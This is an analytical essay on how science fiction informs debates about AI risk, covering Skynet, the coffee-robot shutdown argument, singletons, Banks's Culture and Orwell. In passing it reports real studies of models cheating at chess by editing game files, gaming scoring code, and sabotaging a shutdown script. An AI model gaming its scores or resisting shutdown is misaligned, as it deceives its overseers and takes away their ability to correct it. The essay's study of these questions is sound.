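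Chiang's point about insight is weaker than it looks. A machine could ask whether its plan was a good idea and decide that it was, because the plan would produce many strawberries. Similarly, in Alexander's example, people at Facebook know that users value time with friends offline, but the company has little incentive to act on that knowledge.

Companies exist, so unlike the strawberry picker, they can serve as evidence. They show that an organisation can understand what people value and pursue something else. They also have competitors, regulators and a need for customers, which are some of the restraints that the paperclip example removes. Some commenters thought that Chiang was mainly warning about capitalism and that Alexander had missed the point. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes Chiang's later remark that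 most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it, which supports their reading.

### Understanding a wish and adopting it

Language models seem to have made the monkey's paw obsolete. Anyone who asks a current model how to get their mother out of a burning building will be told to call the fire brigade. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) develops a careful version of this objection. Barnett argues that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones fairly well, so developers may not have to write out a whole morality, as the Outcome Pump's owner would. They could use the model's own judgement of what people want. In 2003, Bostrom had similarly proposed asking a superintelligence to work out "the real intention of our request". Barnett's argument does not claim that Yudkowsky and his colleagues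 expected AI to misunderstand human values.

The usual reply, which also applied to Gemini's verdicts on fictional machines, is that a model can understand an aim without adopting it. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts this but points out that models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they grasp concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early, before anyone trains them to act on those concepts. That may make it easier to train them to be honest.

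A finding from 2025 shows a gap between what models understand and what they do. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, told several models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games, for instance by rewriting the file that recorded the position of the pieces, and won that way in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried to cheat in 11%. In one game, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

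METR found that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 runs, or 30%, on a set of AI research tasks. On a broader set of software tasks, it did so in only 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7%. METR suspected this was because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In one of these, o3 was supposed to make a program faster, but it wrote code that found the correct answer where the scoring program had stored it and interfered with the timing. After one case of cheating, METR asked o3 ten times whether its behaviour had matched what the user intended, and it answered no every time.

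These results support Wiener's warning about scores that differ from what people want, and they support the reply about understanding. A genie that misreads its instructions is a poor comparison for o3, which could say what the user had meant. The results don't support the rest of the paperclip story, because the models cheated within a task and neither study shows them gathering resources for a goal that lasted beyond it. Wiener's step 3 also failed, because the researchers could read what the models had done and throw out the scores. This kind of checking gets harder as models do more work than people have time to review.

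## Skynet as an argument for and against AI risk

Skynet is a military computer network in *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991). People can usually switch off a machine when they catch it doing the wrong thing, but trying to switch off Skynet starts a nuclear war. Some people cite Skynet to explain why AI is dangerous, and others cite it to explain why nobody should take the danger seriously.

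Together the two films contain a threat model with five steps:

1. The United States puts Skynet in charge of its nuclear weapons and takes humans out of the decisions.
2. Skynet learns fast and becomes self-aware. In the second film this happens 25 days after it goes online.
3. Its operators panic and try to shut it down.
4. Skynet treats all people as a threat and starts a nuclear war. In the second film it fires at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.
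5. It builds robots to hunt the survivors, who fight for decades and finally win.

### What researchers reject and what they keep

Researchers who worry about AI have mostly tried to distance themselves from this story. In *The Singularity Controversy*, which sets out what a London think tank learned from several years of studying superintelligence, Eden (2016) found that nearly all serious accounts dismiss the robot uprising as fantasy. Expecting a machine to hate people attributes a human emotion to it for no reason. Eden sees the danger in indifference, like that of people who keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, or of hunters who wiped out the sea mink without setting out to exterminate it.

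The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* adds the focus on consciousness and robots to the list of mistakes. Being hit by a driverless car does the same harm whether or not the car is conscious, so step 2 doesn't need self-awareness. The institute argues that a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't need robots either, because with an internet connection it could make money and pay people to do things for it.

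The *Terminator* films barely support Eden's description of Skynet as malevolent. skluug, a blogger who defended the comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, found no hatred in the dialogue. In the first film a soldier explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat", and in the second it fights back when its operators try to shut it down. Skynet kills people because they could stop it, which is the instrumental convergence that Bostrom and others worry about. skluug suspects that critics have confused Skynet with *The Matrix* (1999), in which an AI gives a speech comparing humanity to a plague. One person who replied admitted to having repeated many of the usual complaints about Skynet before seeing *Terminator 2*, when everything they knew about it came from AI safety researchers explaining how unrealistic it was.

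skluug's own case for worrying has two premises. People may build AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. Neither premise comes from a film, so Skynet serves only as an illustration. But skluug also writes that people tell stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really happen, and that is a much weaker argument. Novelists have described plenty of Martian invasions too. A hostile machine makes a good villain whether or not anyone could build one.

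Researchers have most reason to reject the films' long war. skluug accepts that the films include it because there would be no film if humans had no chance, and concludes that the real danger is "worse than Terminator". In *followup on terminator*, skluug quotes readers who thought this mattered more than the original post had allowed. One complained that the films spend three hours undermining the message for every ten minutes they spend conveying it. Viewers watch people win by fighting robots, so they learn to fear robots and expect courage to help. skluug agreed that the killer robots were the most glaring hole in the post.

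One of the readers thought it more realistic than a war with Skynet that everybody would drop dead at the same moment, poisoned by undetectable drones. That ending assumes a superintelligence too far ahead for anyone to resist, just as the war assumes one that a few ragged soldiers can beat. How long people could resist depends on how large the gap in ability is, and neither story gives a reason to expect a gap of any particular size.

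Two parts of the threat model survive all this: control of weapons and resistance to shutdown. People who avoid comparisons to the film can overlook the first. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes AI systems that seek influence and eventually cause a catastrophe. A Vox journalist used it in an article arguing that an AI disaster wouldn't look like *The Terminator*, and took "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he counted control of the military as a central example of influence, and that this half of his account "really is more like Terminator". He couldn't tell whether the misreading had led to the article's angle or the other way round.

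A comparison with the film also means different things to different listeners. Matthew Yglesias, who has seen both films dozens of times, writes in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* that alignment plays a major role in them, but he thinks most people remember a time-travelling android who gets into fights, because that takes up most of the running time. When a speaker says "like *Terminator*" to mean steps 1 and 3, the listener will often think of step 5.

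### Fetching coffee without a survival instinct

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador doubt that even the resistance to shutdown would carry over to real machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), they argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two evolved together in primates. They need not go together, since orangutans are clever but live mostly alone. In their view, machines did not evolve by natural selection, so they have no survival instinct unless someone builds one in, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

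This is a real objection to the risk argument, and it doesn't depend on the films. LeCun and Zador do rely on fiction at one point, though. They cite Asimov's First Law to show that people can choose a machine's goals, and they present the law as Asimov's recognition of this fact.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, answered them in an online exchange that a forum post preserves as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Let the reward be 1 and the chance of being switched off be p. The robot can expect

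- 1 − p if it leaves the button alone, and
- 1 if it presses the button.

Pressing is better whenever p is above zero. The robot disables the human even though it has no survival instinct and no wish for power.

Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. In Russell's model, this means adding a chance c that pressing the button stops the robot from getting the coffee. Pressing then gives the robot a 1 − c chance of success, so it presses only if p, the chance of being switched off, is greater than c. With a 1% chance of being switched off and a 5% chance of retaliation, it leaves the human alone. Russell's result therefore depends on his assumption that pressing the button carries no risk. That assumption is legitimate for his purpose, which was only to show that a harmless goal can be enough to make a robot act against a person, but the example doesn't show how often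 real machines would face such a choice.

LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and compared it to building a car without brakes. A safeguard does work in the model. If the penalty for harming the human is 1, the value of the coffee, the robot will never press the button unless it is certain to be switched off. But the penalty covers only what the designers thought of. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. That harms nobody, so the penalty doesn't apply, and afterwards no one can stop the robot.

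Russell's best example of people choosing the wrong goal was Facebook. LeCun, who worked there, had mentioned that the company stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. It also supports LeCun, since the company noticed and changed the objective. They disagreed about whether people could still do that with a much more capable system. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio summed up the exchange in much the same way, suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk. TurnTrout, in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, often agreed with Russell and Bengio but found a good deal of confusion on both sides.

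LeCun also said that until someone had a visible path to autonomous AI of any real intelligence, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". That comparison no longer holds, because researchers can now test the question on working systems. In 2025 Palisade Research, which also ran the chess experiment, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. Palisade told o3 to allow the shutdown, but it sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that o3 complied when they explicitly told it to prioritise shutdown over finishing the problems. The sabotage resembles Russell's coffee robot and the compliance resembles LeCun's brakes, though o3 had little to gain from staying on in either experiment.

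### "It is only science fiction"

In 2023 the cryptographer Matthew Green asked whether the AI safety community was really split between people with concerns that someone could address and "people who saw Terminator too many times". His remark suggests an argument that people make fairly often, usually without spelling it out:

1. Machines that turn on humanity come from science fiction.
2. What comes from science fiction isn't real.
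3. So machines won't turn on humanity.

The second premise is false. The forum post *Current AI harms are also sci-fi* points out that people who dismiss future dangers this way often accept present ones that were also once fiction. In Isaac Asimov's story "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), the authorities arrest a man because a computer has predicted a crime, and police forces have since used software to predict crime. In Damon Knight's "Thing of Beauty" (1958), a man enters a machine's drawing in an art competition and wins. In 2022, an image made with the AI program Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair.

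The examples vary in quality. A reader objected that AI art isn't a harm. For algorithmic bias, the post cites a 1953 comic in which robots discriminate against one another by the colour of their casing, but the comic was a parable about American racism and had little to do with computers. Anyone who searches seventy years of science fiction for something resembling today's news will find it. Still, one real counterexample refutes a premise that allows no exceptions.

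Another reader replied that hardly anyone means the argument so crudely. According to this reader, sceptics mean that nothing clearly points to an AI catastrophe in the near future, and that nobody can describe how one could happen using only things known to work. The scenarios people do describe often rely on other inventions from fiction, such as nanotechnology or secret "backdoors" into the human mind. The reader concluded that anyone who still feels the catastrophe is imminent has probably been treating science fiction as a guide. A few stories that came true don't change this much, because faster-than-light ships and antigravity are as far away as ever.

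This is a much better argument, and Yudkowsky's warning about starting from films supports it. One of its two claims is that evidence for the danger is missing. That could always change, and it has since, at least on whether machines can act on their own for long periods and whether they sometimes work around their instructions. The sceptic's complaint about nanotechnology still holds against any scenario that depends on it.

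The other claim is that a belief someone got from films deserves less trust. That is right, but only the film's contribution to the belief should be discounted. Suppose a woman who would otherwise have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% put it at 20% after seeing *Terminator 2*. When she realises that the film was no evidence, she should go back to 5%. She has no reason to go to zero, because a screenwriter's choice of villain doesn't make that villain any less likely to exist. If she later reads Russell's argument, the film has no bearing on whether the argument is good.

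### Do people get their fears from films?

The sceptic's explanation also assumes that people get these fears from films, which is plausible. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner replies to Green that people judge an unfamiliar danger by whatever examples come to mind. History has few examples of a new technology threatening everyone, so they use *The Terminator*. Drezner is surprised that they don't do this more often.

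Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting fears from the cinema. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether watching science fiction is linked to opinions of these weapons, in a study they published in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of the weapons and which of a list of popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half got the questions about films first, to put killer robots in their minds. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" affected the answers.

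Neither the phrase nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on opposition to the weapons. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose them. Answering the questions about films first strengthened this tendency, but Young and Carpenter found this extra effect only among the most devoted fans. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill.

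The study counts against the idea that a frightening label creates the fear. Carpenter had found the same thing in an earlier survey, and concluded that people fear killer robots because the robots themselves are scary. Later research suggests that people also pay attention to how the weapons work. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in which people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target.

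Young and Carpenter's study is weak evidence that films don't matter. With about 500 people in each half of the sample, a comparison of two percentages near 50% has a margin of error of roughly six points, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers could decide who was reminded of the films but not who had grown up with them, and nearly everyone in both halves had probably known about the Terminator for years. Heavy viewers may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to what they watch. Finally, the study concerns weapons that people build to kill, and someone could oppose those without ever having thought about an AI taking over.

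### Three scholarly critics

Explaining why people believe something, as Chiang does with the paperclip fear, can leave open whether it is true. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on how American politicians came to support the search for dangerous asteroids after a comet struck Jupiter and, soon afterwards, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* filled cinemas. The films help explain that support, but astronomers still had to find the asteroids with telescopes. Several scholars who criticise the place of science fiction in thinking about AI mix explanations of why people believe in the risk with direct objections to the argument for it.

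Teresa Heffernan, a literary scholar who edited the collection *Cyborg Futures* (2019), objects to reading fiction literally. In her view, technologists treat stories about artificial people as predictions or even blueprints, and miss what the stories reveal about the people who tell them. This is a good reason to stop citing Skynet as a forecast. But her argument is about how to read fiction, so someone who fully accepts it can still believe that a machine might resist being switched off.

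In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba argues that science fiction can supply metaphors but no valid forecasts, because it is drama written for a popular audience. He traces speculation about AI to engineers' taste for the genre, to religious longing and to the interests of AI companies, which he thinks benefit from sounding responsible. He adds that most scholars of existential risk are white men from wealthy countries. All this might explain why the idea spread and who found it attractive. One could easily make a similar list for the sceptics, some of whom work for companies that would rather avoid regulation.

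Grba also disputes the argument itself. He sees no reason why software with a set goal would work out the concept of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. Bostrom and Russell would agree, since in their account control is only a means, as it is for the coffee robot. Grba's more serious complaint is that Bostrom assumes superintelligence is possible without explaining how it would arise. He also says that predictions about superintelligence are worthless without a precise definition of intelligence, which seems too strict. A heat-seeking missile, the Future of Life Institute's example, is dangerous to its target whether or not anyone has defined "goal". Grba even finds it plausible, as Russell worries, that engineers may irreversibly hand critical tasks to systems they can't adequately control, which is step 1 of the Skynet story.

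Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked at how such scenarios reach politicians. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament that September. Bareis and colleagues think the story's drama helps explain its success, and that the story draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Their political history isn't always reliable. They credit the investor Marc Andreessen, among others, with helping bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, although he has publicly ridiculed the idea.

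Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024 and read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many of the papers described AI in human terms, and a considerable number relied on machines becoming conscious. Estimates of when disaster would strike or how likely it was were very common. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money and politics that any advanced AI would depend on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures these papers describe are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritize.

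The gap they found is real, but it shows only that the papers are incomplete, not that their conclusion is wrong. Casting doubt on the conclusion requires arguing that the missing factors would prevent a takeover. David Thorstad tries to do this in one of the 81 papers. He argues that AI can't keep improving itself at an accelerating rate, because research gets harder as it goes on and computer hardware is running into physical limits. This directly challenges the fast takeoff, including Skynet's 25 days, but it has less force against the coffee robot, which never had to improve itself.

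The choice of databases also limits what the review can establish. Bareis and colleagues wanted strictly vetted papers, but they note that most of the debate takes place in books and blogs. Their search therefore left out many of the people who developed the argument, though it included a paper on creating humanoid robots as humanity's "heirs".

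## The Culture and Nineteen Eighty-Four as pictures of a single world power

Many people who think about advanced AI worry more about a victory that nobody could ever reverse than about a decades-long war like the one between Skynet and the surviving humans, in which neither side can finish off the other. To picture such lasting power, they often turn to Iain M. Banks's Culture, a society of plenty run by kindly machines, or to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), which describes dictatorships that expect to rule for ever. The theory of lasting power comes from Bostrom, who didn't use a story.

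### Bostrom's singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that the decision-maker at the top of a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth wouldn't qualify if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach.

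The definition leaves open who the decision-maker is. It could be a world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or rival AIs that merge, as the American and Chinese systems do in one ending of *AI 2027*. Even without a ruler, Bostrom says, all advanced cultures would together count as one agency if they came to hold the same basic values. A singleton needn't be oppressive or even noticeable. A machine might enforce a few background rules and otherwise leave people to pursue their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

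All these forms can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could end arms races, stop a rush into space from using up resources that everyone might have shared, and change the conditions that favour the greediest lineages. It would provide the authority missing from the LessWrong blogger's slow takeoff. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad, with no better-run neighbour to copy and nobody outside to intervene. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government couldn't escape by moving abroad.

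Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states, and he expects the trend to continue. Surveillance and reliable lie detection could make central control easier, though cryptography could make it harder. A group with a decisive lead in AI could also stop everyone else from catching up.

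The trend has been uneven. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, largely because empires broke up. The broad definition makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy but less informative, since a permanent police state and a galaxy whose inhabitants had freely agreed to be kind would both confirm it.

### Whether the Culture is a singleton

Banks wrote about the Culture from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) until shortly before his death in 2013. Its citizens have no money and no need to work, and they live on ships and artificial worlds run by superintelligent Minds. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) quotes Banks's description of the humans' status as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

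The Culture fails Bostrom's test because it has neighbours. In *Consider Phlebas* it is at war with the Idirans, a religious empire strong enough to do it great damage. In *Excession* (1996) it encounters an object from a civilisation far beyond its own. The Minds split over whether to approach the object with curiosity or use it to trap the Affront, a cruel and warlike species.

One could argue that the Minds form a single agency in Bostrom's broad sense because they share basic values and disagree only about methods. That might account for the split, but the Idirans would still be a rival power outside the Culture.

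So anyone who pictures the Culture as a friendly singleton is picturing a society that outsiders can resist and its own citizens can leave. Bostrom says a singleton would lack these protections, among others. Even if Banks is right about how his Minds would behave among rivals, he hasn't shown how they would behave without them.

### A winning strategy at somebody else's game

Dario Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes how AI might defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years. Near the end, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, turns to Banks's novel *The Player of Games* (1988), in which a champion game player from the Culture visits a brutal empire that chooses its leaders through an enormously complicated game. The argument runs as follows:

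1. The game is so complex that a player's strategy reflects the player's political and moral outlook.
2. The visitor plays according to the Culture's values and beats the emperor.
3. So those values win even at a game designed by a ruthless society.
4. So the Culture's values are "a winning strategy".

Steps 1 and 2 are true in the novel. Step 3 is less certain because the visitor is one of the best players in a civilisation of trillions, and one match isn't enough to tell whether he won because of his values or his talent. Step 4 treats a fictional match as evidence, but Banks, a socialist who liked the Culture, decided who would win.

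Banks also decided several other things that the summary leaves out. The Culture is already far more advanced than the empire and could crush it by force. Its Minds arrange the visit as part of a plan to bring the empire down. The hero goes because a drone, one of the Culture's smaller thinking machines, has lured him into cheating at another game and is blackmailing him. The empire falls apart once the game is discredited, but only because Banks made the game the basis of all authority there. If he had given the empire equal weapons and a Mind of its own, the hero could have played just as well and changed nothing. The Minds are also well-meaning because Banks wrote them that way, and he offers no method that an engineer could copy to make them so.

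Amodei also gives reasons that don't depend on the novel. He thinks intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy are hard to argue with and build on one another. If children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, it is a short step to saying that no one's children should, and another to saying that people should work together to prevent these deaths. He believes similar steps lead to the rule of law and democracy, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

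These reasons are about persuasion, while the novel is about a contest, and the phrase "winning strategy" makes the two easy to confuse because it covers both. An idea that persuades most people will prevail only if the people in power need their agreement. So far, rulers have usually needed the agreement of at least their soldiers and officials. But Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), points out that autocracies are limited by their need for humans to carry out orders, and that AI could remove this limit. If he is right, moral intuitions would constrain rulers much less in the world that both essays are about.

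Amodei doesn't expect good values to win unaided. He writes in the 2024 essay that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He proposes an "entente" in which democracies secure their supply of chips, keep chips from their adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. They would then share the benefits with countries that support them, and with luck reach an "eternal 1991" in which democracies stay on top. This plan is closer to the plot of *The Player of Games* than his own summary of the novel is, because in both the plan and the novel the side with the better values is also much stronger.

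In a footnote, Amodei admits to breaking his own rule against bringing in science fiction, and defends the genre as one of the few sources of "expansive thought experiments about the future". That is a good reason to read Banks, but readers have to take his word for what would happen, whereas they can work out the result of Galileo's thought experiment for themselves.

### The destination without the route

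Boucher and McAvan quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as calling the Culture novels "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning a future after AI reaches human level. They also quote him as saying that the series represents "how the universe would look after humanity has built AI" and humans live alongside it.

As a goal, the Culture only has to be attractive and make sense. It would be a poor forecast, partly because in Banks's books several humanoid species from other planets founded it thousands of years ago, and its agents secretly study Earth in the 1970s. Readers see a finished society and learn very little about how its founders handed power to machines and found that they could trust them. Companies such as DeepMind still have to get through that transition.

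Boucher and McAvan, of Deakin University, argue that technology leaders misread Banks's Culture novels as blueprints and that Banks was deliberately ambivalent about the Culture. A character who sides with the Culture's enemies tells one of its agents, "You're ruled by your machines." The Culture's secret service, Special Circumstances, does things that ordinary citizens would find shameful. In their reading, the promise of utopia helps executives excuse manipulation and hardship in the present.

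The point about Special Circumstances is a good objection to step 4. The Culture wouldn't need a department for dirty tricks if its values won by themselves. The claim about executives has much less support. Boucher and McAvan show that several executives praise Banks, and that Elon Musk's family office is called Excession, but they don't trace any company's decisions about AI to the novels. They also misreport Amodei as saying that the Culture's values win because AI cuts short competition and violence. He credits the moral force of many small decisions, and says that AI would only bring people to the same place sooner.

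### A question for the aliens

Amodei's second essay, a 20,000-word warning that Kahn (2026) dates to 26 January 2026, opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. A panel asks an astronomer who hopes to represent humanity at a meeting with aliens what one question she would ask them. She would ask how they survived "this technological adolescence without destroying yourself". Amodei writes that he keeps thinking of this scene and wishes he had the aliens' answer. Near the end of the essay he imagines, as Sagan did, the same story playing out on thousands of worlds.

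He takes his title from the film *Contact*, along with his view of the situation as a dangerous stage that a species either outgrows or dies in. His account of the risks doesn't depend on the film. He asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appeared somewhere in the world. He also points to deception, blackmail and cheating that developers have already seen in AI models.

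The metaphor does suggest that humanity can't avoid the test, a claim that needs its own argument. Amodei argues for it separately, saying that powerful AI is simple enough to build that if one company or country holds back, others will carry on.

The aliens' answer might also be less useful than it sounds, because only survivors could give one. Suppose a thousand civilisations each had a 1% chance of surviving by luck. About ten would survive, and each could sincerely credit its survival to wise policies. To judge whether those policies helped, the astronomer would have to know how many of the other 990 had followed the same ones and died anyway.

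Amodei uses *Nineteen Eighty-Four* more directly. He argues that an authoritarian country must not be the first to have AI that builds better AI, and adds that even a balance of power wouldn't remove the danger. The world could still divide into autocratic spheres, as in Orwell's novel. Each government would be too strong for its rivals to conquer, and its citizens couldn't overthrow it because they would have no powerful AI. The novel illustrates this outcome, but the argument depends on the gap in power between governments and citizens, and would be much weaker if citizens had comparable AI.

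### What Caplan took from Orwell

Three superstates, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, share the world of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and fight a permanent war that none of them can win, so that world, like the Culture, isn't a singleton. The economist Bryan Caplan used the novel in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asked whether twentieth-century totalitarian governments fell because such governments always fall or because they were unlucky.

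Caplan takes from Orwell a list of four ways a ruling group can lose power: foreigners conquer it, the masses revolt, a discontented middle group forms beneath it, or it loses the will to rule. He then uses history to judge which of these matter. Nazi Germany fell to conquest, and Caplan sees no sign that anything else would have removed Hitler. Stalin and Mao were secure even while millions of their people starved. Their systems softened after they died because Khrushchev, Deng Xiaoping and eventually Gorbachev were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

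The leaders' doubts came partly from seeing that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Caplan thinks this left totalitarian governments with two bad options. If they allowed contact with the outside world, their future leaders would lose faith, and if they cut themselves off like North Korea, they would fall behind and become easy to conquer. A totalitarian world government would face neither danger, because its leaders would have nothing better to compare it with and no rival could overtake it if it stagnated.

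Caplan admits that the evidence for this is thin because there have been so few totalitarian states. He counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. But these events happened, so a historian could dispute his account of them.

Caplan also departs from the novel on its most famous invention, the telescreen, which watches people through their own television sets. He doubts that it would make a dictatorship last longer, since the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. In his view, the danger to the rulers comes from secret sceptics inside the party, so he takes more interest in the novel's passing remark that scientists are still trying to discover what another person is thinking. Rulers might one day use brain scans to keep sceptics from being promoted, drugs to make people docile, or embryo screening to select for obedience. A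 drug that stopped ageing could remove the problem of succession, and Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if they had had one.

He doesn't discuss how AI could do some of this work. A ruler who could hand enforcement to machines would need fewer loyal officials, so it would matter less if officials envied the goods sold in other countries. But the ruler would have to be sure that the machines would obey, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

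### The use of an enemy

Caplan treats a world state's lack of enemies as a source of strength. But he also repeats Orwell's suggestion that war keeps the three superstates loyal to their ideologies, so that "they prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn". If so, a government that conquered everyone would lose the enemies it needs along with the foreign societies that its people might prefer. Caplan doesn't say which loss matters more.

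Orwell's world avoids the choice because all three states are equally poor and equally unbeatable. Each has an enemy that nobody would want to defect to. Orwell stipulates this balance, and Caplan himself later found it hard to believe. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 1*, the first of a series of Econlib blog posts on the political treatise inside the novel, he wrote that Orwell almost surely didn't mean to predict this particular arrangement. In Part 6 he picked out what is probably its least plausible feature, which is that the three powers fight an atomic war, realise that a few more bombs would finish them all, and stop without ever making an agreement.

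In a passage of non-fiction preserved on Econlib, Orwell wrote that the "everlasting slave empire" the writer James Burnham seemed to expect "will not be established, or, if established, will not endure", because slavery was no longer a stable basis for society. He could have been wrong, but anyone who cites *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as his forecast of permanent tyranny has to explain why he predicted the opposite in his non-fiction.

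### Caplan's numbers

Caplan puts the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years, and last for at least another thousand, at 5%. He also gives figures that depend on what else happens:

| If this happens | Chance of lasting world totalitarianism |
|---|---|
| The number of countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
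| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These are guesses, as Caplan says, but they can be checked against one another. If a single world government carries a 25% risk and the total risk is 5%, the chance of a single world government can't be more than 20%, because 0.2 × 25% = 5%. Yet elsewhere in the chapter he says world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than half, the total risk should be above 12.5%, so his three statements are inconsistent.

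Bostrom suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI could subdue the rest and establish a world government. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly for the leader to keep a monopoly. The strength of that reply depends on the speed of takeoff. If a rival is always six months behind and the leader's systems double in capability every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If they double every month, the factor is 64, and the rival may not get the chance to use what it has copied.

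Caplan also warns people who work on global catastrophes that exaggerated talk of doom could become the excuse for a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes Bostrom's later argument that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against a wide range of dangerous technologies. He adds that the strength of this reason depends on how likely it is that such technologies exist to be discovered. Both could be right, since a world government might prevent an engineered plague and also become a tyranny. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours now cites Caplan's chapter on its page *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

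### The case against any singleton

Bostrom, Caplan and Amodei all think that a single power could last, but Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that none can. The essay calls the idea of a singleton obviously inspired by science fiction, but grants that science fiction can be careful speculation and argues against the idea on its merits.

According to the essay, minds and governments hold together only while they work against outside resistance. Any large power has to divide its work among armies, ministries and regions, which have their own interests even when they agree about ultimate goals. Once the last external enemy is gone, all they can gain is power over one another. A superintelligent machine would face the same trouble if, say, its data centres on two coasts began to disagree. Its values would also become outdated as it changed the world, much as Americans no longer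 agree on what eighteenth-century liberty requires. Caplan made a similar point about Orwell's Party in a comment on Econlib, writing that Orwell "grossly underrated" conflict between its factions and that he would expect such conflict to destabilise most totalitarian regimes.

The historical evidence for this is mixed. From the late 1630s until the 1850s, Japan had hardly any foreign enemies and more than two hundred lords with their own armed followers, and it fought no major war. The arrangement began to break down after American warships arrived in 1853, which fits Caplan's account of isolated states better than Palladium's.

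Bostrom had already allowed for much internal disagreement. His singleton can contain many independent agents with conflicting goals, provided that something at the top can stop any of them from overthrowing it. The United States has rival agencies and bitter politics, but has had only one civil war in about 240 years. Palladium is more convincing against a singleton that is a perfectly unified machine, pursuing one fixed goal across the galaxy forever. Something close to that is a premise of many arguments about AI.

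The Palladium essay also makes a mathematical argument. For years, researchers at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for AI designs that would provably keep their goals while improving themselves, and didn't find one. The essay suggests that they were bound to fail, because results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem limit what a formal system can prove about itself. For example, a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so a machine can't use that kind of proof to show that its own reasoning is sound.

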